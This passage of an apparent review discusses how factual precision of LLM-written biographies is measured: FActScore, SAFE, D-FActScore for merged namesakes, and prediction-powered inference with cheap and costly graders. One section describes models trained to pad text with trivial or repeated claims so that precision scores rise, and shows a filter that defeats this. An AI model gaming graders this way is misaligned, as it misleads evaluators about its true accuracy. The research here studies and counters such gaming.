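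Most of the 73.3% for birth dates are real disagreements with Wikidata rather than empty fields, because Boudourides selected the philosophers by year of birth and Wikidata has a date for practically all of them. Not all of these disagreements are large. The model gave Fischer's birth date as April 22, 1824 instead of July 23, 1824, which counts as a complete miss although the year is right. The matching rule accepts a wrong day if the year and month are right. When Boudourides required the exact date, the F1 score for birth dates fell from 0.21 to 0.15.

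Differences in naming could account for some of the other mismatches. If Wikidata recorded a philosopher as a citizen of Prussia and the model answered "Germany", the rule would count a mismatch. Citizenship still has the lowest rate, perhaps because there are few plausible countries and a person's name often suggests the right one.

DBpedia resolved very few of the mismatches, between 5 and 60 per field. For dates of death, it confirmed 7 of 794. But DBpedia takes its data from Wikipedia, so a fact that one database lacks may well be missing from the other. Boudourides did not keep the individual DBpedia results, so nobody can now check which values it confirmed.

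The percentage of unconfirmed values also depends on the denominator. The first version of the study divided the number of unconfirmed values by the number of values that did not match Wikidata, rather than by the number of all values the model gave. For citizenship, that calculation gives about 97% instead of 40%, using the same answers and databases.

The study is therefore good evidence that GPT-4.1 mini often gets the exact dates of these philosophers wrong, but not that nine in ten of the influences it named are false. Checking a random sample of 100 unmatched values per field by hand would give an estimate of the real share of false values, with a margin of error of at most about 10 percentage points. Recording contradictions separately from empty fields would help even without a manual check.

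### Trivial and repeated claims

Trivial and repeated claims can also distort the score, since they count as much as informative ones. *Core* tests how far a model can raise its score by making such claims and proposes a filter that a grader can apply after splitting the text into facts and before checking them.

The filter removes facts that the original sentence does not imply. If one fact implies another, it keeps only one of them. To decide which facts to keep, it gives each a weight based on how surprising it is. The researchers start with a list $H$ of statements that are true of almost any subject of a biography, such as that the subject is a person, exists or is famous. The weight of a fact $c$ is

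$$w(c) = \min_{h \in H}\left[-\log p(c \mid h)\right]$$

where $p(c \mid h)$ is the probability of the fact given statement $h$, as estimated by a small language model. The program then selects the compatible set of facts with the highest total weight.

Suppose a biography of Ilse Varnholt yields three facts, with these invented probabilities:

| Fact | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Varnholt is a person | 1 | 0 |
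| Varnholt is a scientist | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| Varnholt is a marine biologist | 0.001 | 6.9 |

The first fact has no weight, so the filter drops it. The third implies the second, so the filter can keep only one of them, and it keeps "marine biologist" because that is more informative. If Varnholt is a chemist, filtering lowers the biography's score from 67% (two of three facts true) to zero.

The filter also stops a model from getting partial credit by naming several alternatives. If a model claims that a coin landed on both heads and tails, ordinary splitting produces two claims, one of which can be counted as true. The filter can instead keep the combined claim, which is false.

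To test it, the researchers trained two models, Mistral 7B and the much weaker GPT-2, to write biographies full of either trivial facts or repetition. The repetitive texts also listed alternatives for facts the model was unsure of. The table gives the factual precision of each kind of text in percent.

| Text | FActScore | FActScore with filter | SAFE | SAFE with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary biographies | 54.0 | 49.6 | 61.7 | 61.3 |
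| Mistral, trivial facts | 83.0 | 36.2 | 84.8 | 29.6 |
| Mistral, repetition | 78.0 | 21.9 | 80.6 | 14.5 |
| GPT-2, trivial facts | 82.2 | 0.7 | 70.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-2, repetition | 35.4 | 5.4 | 36.0 | 4.4 |

Without the filter, GPT-2 scores 28 points higher than Mistral does with ordinary biographies, by writing almost nothing of substance, but the filter brings GPT-2's score close to zero. Repeating a fact raises GPT-2's score much less than stating trivial facts does, probably because a model has to produce at least one true fact about a person before it can repeat it.

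In another experiment, the researchers made about half of the supported facts in ordinary biographies false, then added trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the altered biographies got a higher FActScore than the originals, but this never happened when the filter was used.

The filter changes scores much less for ordinary text. It lowered the FActScore of Mistral's ordinary biographies by 4.4 points and their SAFE score by 0.4. Padding is therefore a serious risk mainly when developers train a model to score well on factual precision, like the model that answered a question about Diego Suarez with general remarks about garden designers. The evidence for the filter is indirect, because the researchers checked whether scores moved in the expected direction but did not ask people to judge which facts were trivial. A different list of obvious statements could remove different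 facts.

In the same experiments, instructions that produce smaller facts barely changed the FActScore of the ordinary biographies, which went from 54.0% to 53.9%. SAFE, which starts from the same splitting instructions as FActScore but checks against web search, gave 61.7%. For this model, the choice of source apparently mattered far more than the size of the facts, although the comparison is rough because SAFE's extra processing steps may have contributed. Splitting mattered more for the trivial texts, which scored 83.0% with the usual instructions and 75.9% with those that produce smaller facts.

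### When two people share a name

Checking facts one at a time also misses biographies that merge namesakes, such as the two Dick Hanleys. In another example from *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, a model combined three men called John Hemming into one explorer. Wikipedia supported every fact, so the biography had a FActScore of 100%.

The researchers propose a variant called D-FActScore, which adds two steps before the checking:

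1. The grader groups the facts by the person they seem to describe, judging only from the wording of the text.
2. It finds the one Wikipedia entry that best matches each group.
3. It checks all the facts in the group against that entry alone.

The Hemming biography reads as though it describes one man, so all its facts form one group, and only 71% of them are true of the best match. If a text makes clear that it covers two people, the facts form two groups and each is matched to its own Wikipedia page, so a model that keeps namesakes apart is not penalized.

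Annotators applied both methods to 300 biographies, 100 from each of three models. The last two columns show how many people a reader would think each text described and how many it actually drew on.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People apparent to a reader | People actually included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

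Llama scores higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. The researchers found that Llama was good at copying sentences from its sources, which keeps single facts accurate, but worse at telling namesakes apart. ChatGPT usually wrote about two people and made it clear that there were two.

An automatic version, with GPT-3.5 grouping the facts and ChatGPT checking them, put the three models in the same order on D-FActScore. But it was too lenient. Llama's score dropped 9 points between the two measures, compared with 16 when annotators did the grading, and ChatGPT's dropped 2 points instead of 6.

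These drops don't show how often models confuse people in ordinary biography tests. The researchers chose names that several people share. They also gave the models Wikipedia passages, often about more than one of those people, instead of having them write without sources. FActScore's list mostly avoids the problem of shared names because it includes only names that lead to a single Wikipedia page.

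D-FActScore works because Wikipedia gives each person a separate page. If a doctoral student has no Wikipedia page, a grader that searches the web would first have to work out which LinkedIn profile and publication list belong to the same person.

Grouping also misses false connections between true statements about the same subject. The paper's example is a sentence claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million inhabitants because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, so a method that checks them separately finds no error.

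### Combining a cheap grader with a costly one

A cheap grader can be useful even if its scores are wrong, as long as someone measures its mistakes. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, has a trusted but expensive grader label a small sample that the cheap grader also labels. It then uses the difference between their labels to correct the cheap grader's average over a much larger set.

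With $X_j$ for the costly grader's label of fact $j$ (1 if supported, 0 if not), $Y_j$ for the cheap grader's label of the same fact and $\tilde{Y}_i$ for its labels on $N$ further facts, the estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(X_j - \lambda Y_j\right) + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde{Y}_i$$

The weight $\lambda$ controls how much the estimate relies on the cheap grader. At 0 the formula uses only the costly labels.

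Suppose a costly grader and a cheap one check the same 250 facts, and the costly grader marks 62% as supported while the cheap one marks 75%. For every 100 facts, the cheap grader accepts 15 that the costly one rejects, and rejects 2 that the costly one accepts. On another 10,000 facts, the cheap grader marks 77% as supported.

| Method | Estimate (%) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap labels only | 77.0 | 0.8 |
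| Costly labels only | 62.0 | 6.0 |
| Combined, $\lambda = 1$ | 64.0 | 4.9 |
| Combined, $\lambda = 0.72$ | 63.4 | 4.6 |

The cheap labels alone give a very precise but biased estimate. The combined estimate corrects the bias, and with the best weight its margin of error is as small as that from about 420 costly labels. These margins treat facts as independent, so real ones would be wider. The gain depends on how closely the two graders agree about individual facts, which the 0.99 correlation between model averages in *OpenFActScore* does not measure.

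*Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* extends the method to several cheap graders with different prices. It uses the labelled sample to estimate how closely the graders' labels are related. It then uses those estimates to calculate how many items each grader, or combination of graders, should label within a fixed budget, and how much weight each should have. With a small budget, it relies on the cheapest graders, adding more expensive ones as the budget grows.

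One of its tests compares Gemini 2.5 Pro's biographies of 524 computer scientists with facts already collected about them. For example, a biography that says Richard Hamming joined Bell Labs in 1945 is inconsistent if the collected facts give the year as 1946.

The costly label was a majority vote over five judgements by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The cheap graders were small groups of copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Up to three copies gave their reasoning on a pair, and another copy read it and answered yes, no or uncertain. If the answer was uncertain, the copies could see each other's reasoning and try again. If the answer was still uncertain after the last permitted round, the program chose at random. Adding copies improved accuracy more than adding a second round.

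The researchers simulated the procedure 500,000 times with 250 costly labels each time. At every budget they tried, the new method had a smaller average error than the alternatives, which included using the costly labels alone, adding one cheap grader, and adding all the cheap graders together.

The method also produces 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true value in 95% of repetitions. At large budgets, they contained it about one percentage point less often. This shortfall occurs when the number of cheap labels grows but the number of costly ones does not, and it disappeared with 1,000 costly labels. With 10 costly labels, the intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time, although the method still had the smallest average error.

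This test treats Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdict on biographies that it wrote itself as the true value. If the model tends to overlook a certain kind of error in its own text, the interval will be centred on the wrong number, however many labels there are. The researchers cite an earlier finding of over 95% agreement with human labellers, but it comes from 100 judgements by ChatGPT, not Gemini.

If people were the costly grader, the same method would estimate what they would have found by checking every fact. Each new model would need its own human labels, because a cheap grader's mistakes depend on which model wrote the text, as ChatGPT's did in Min and colleagues' test.
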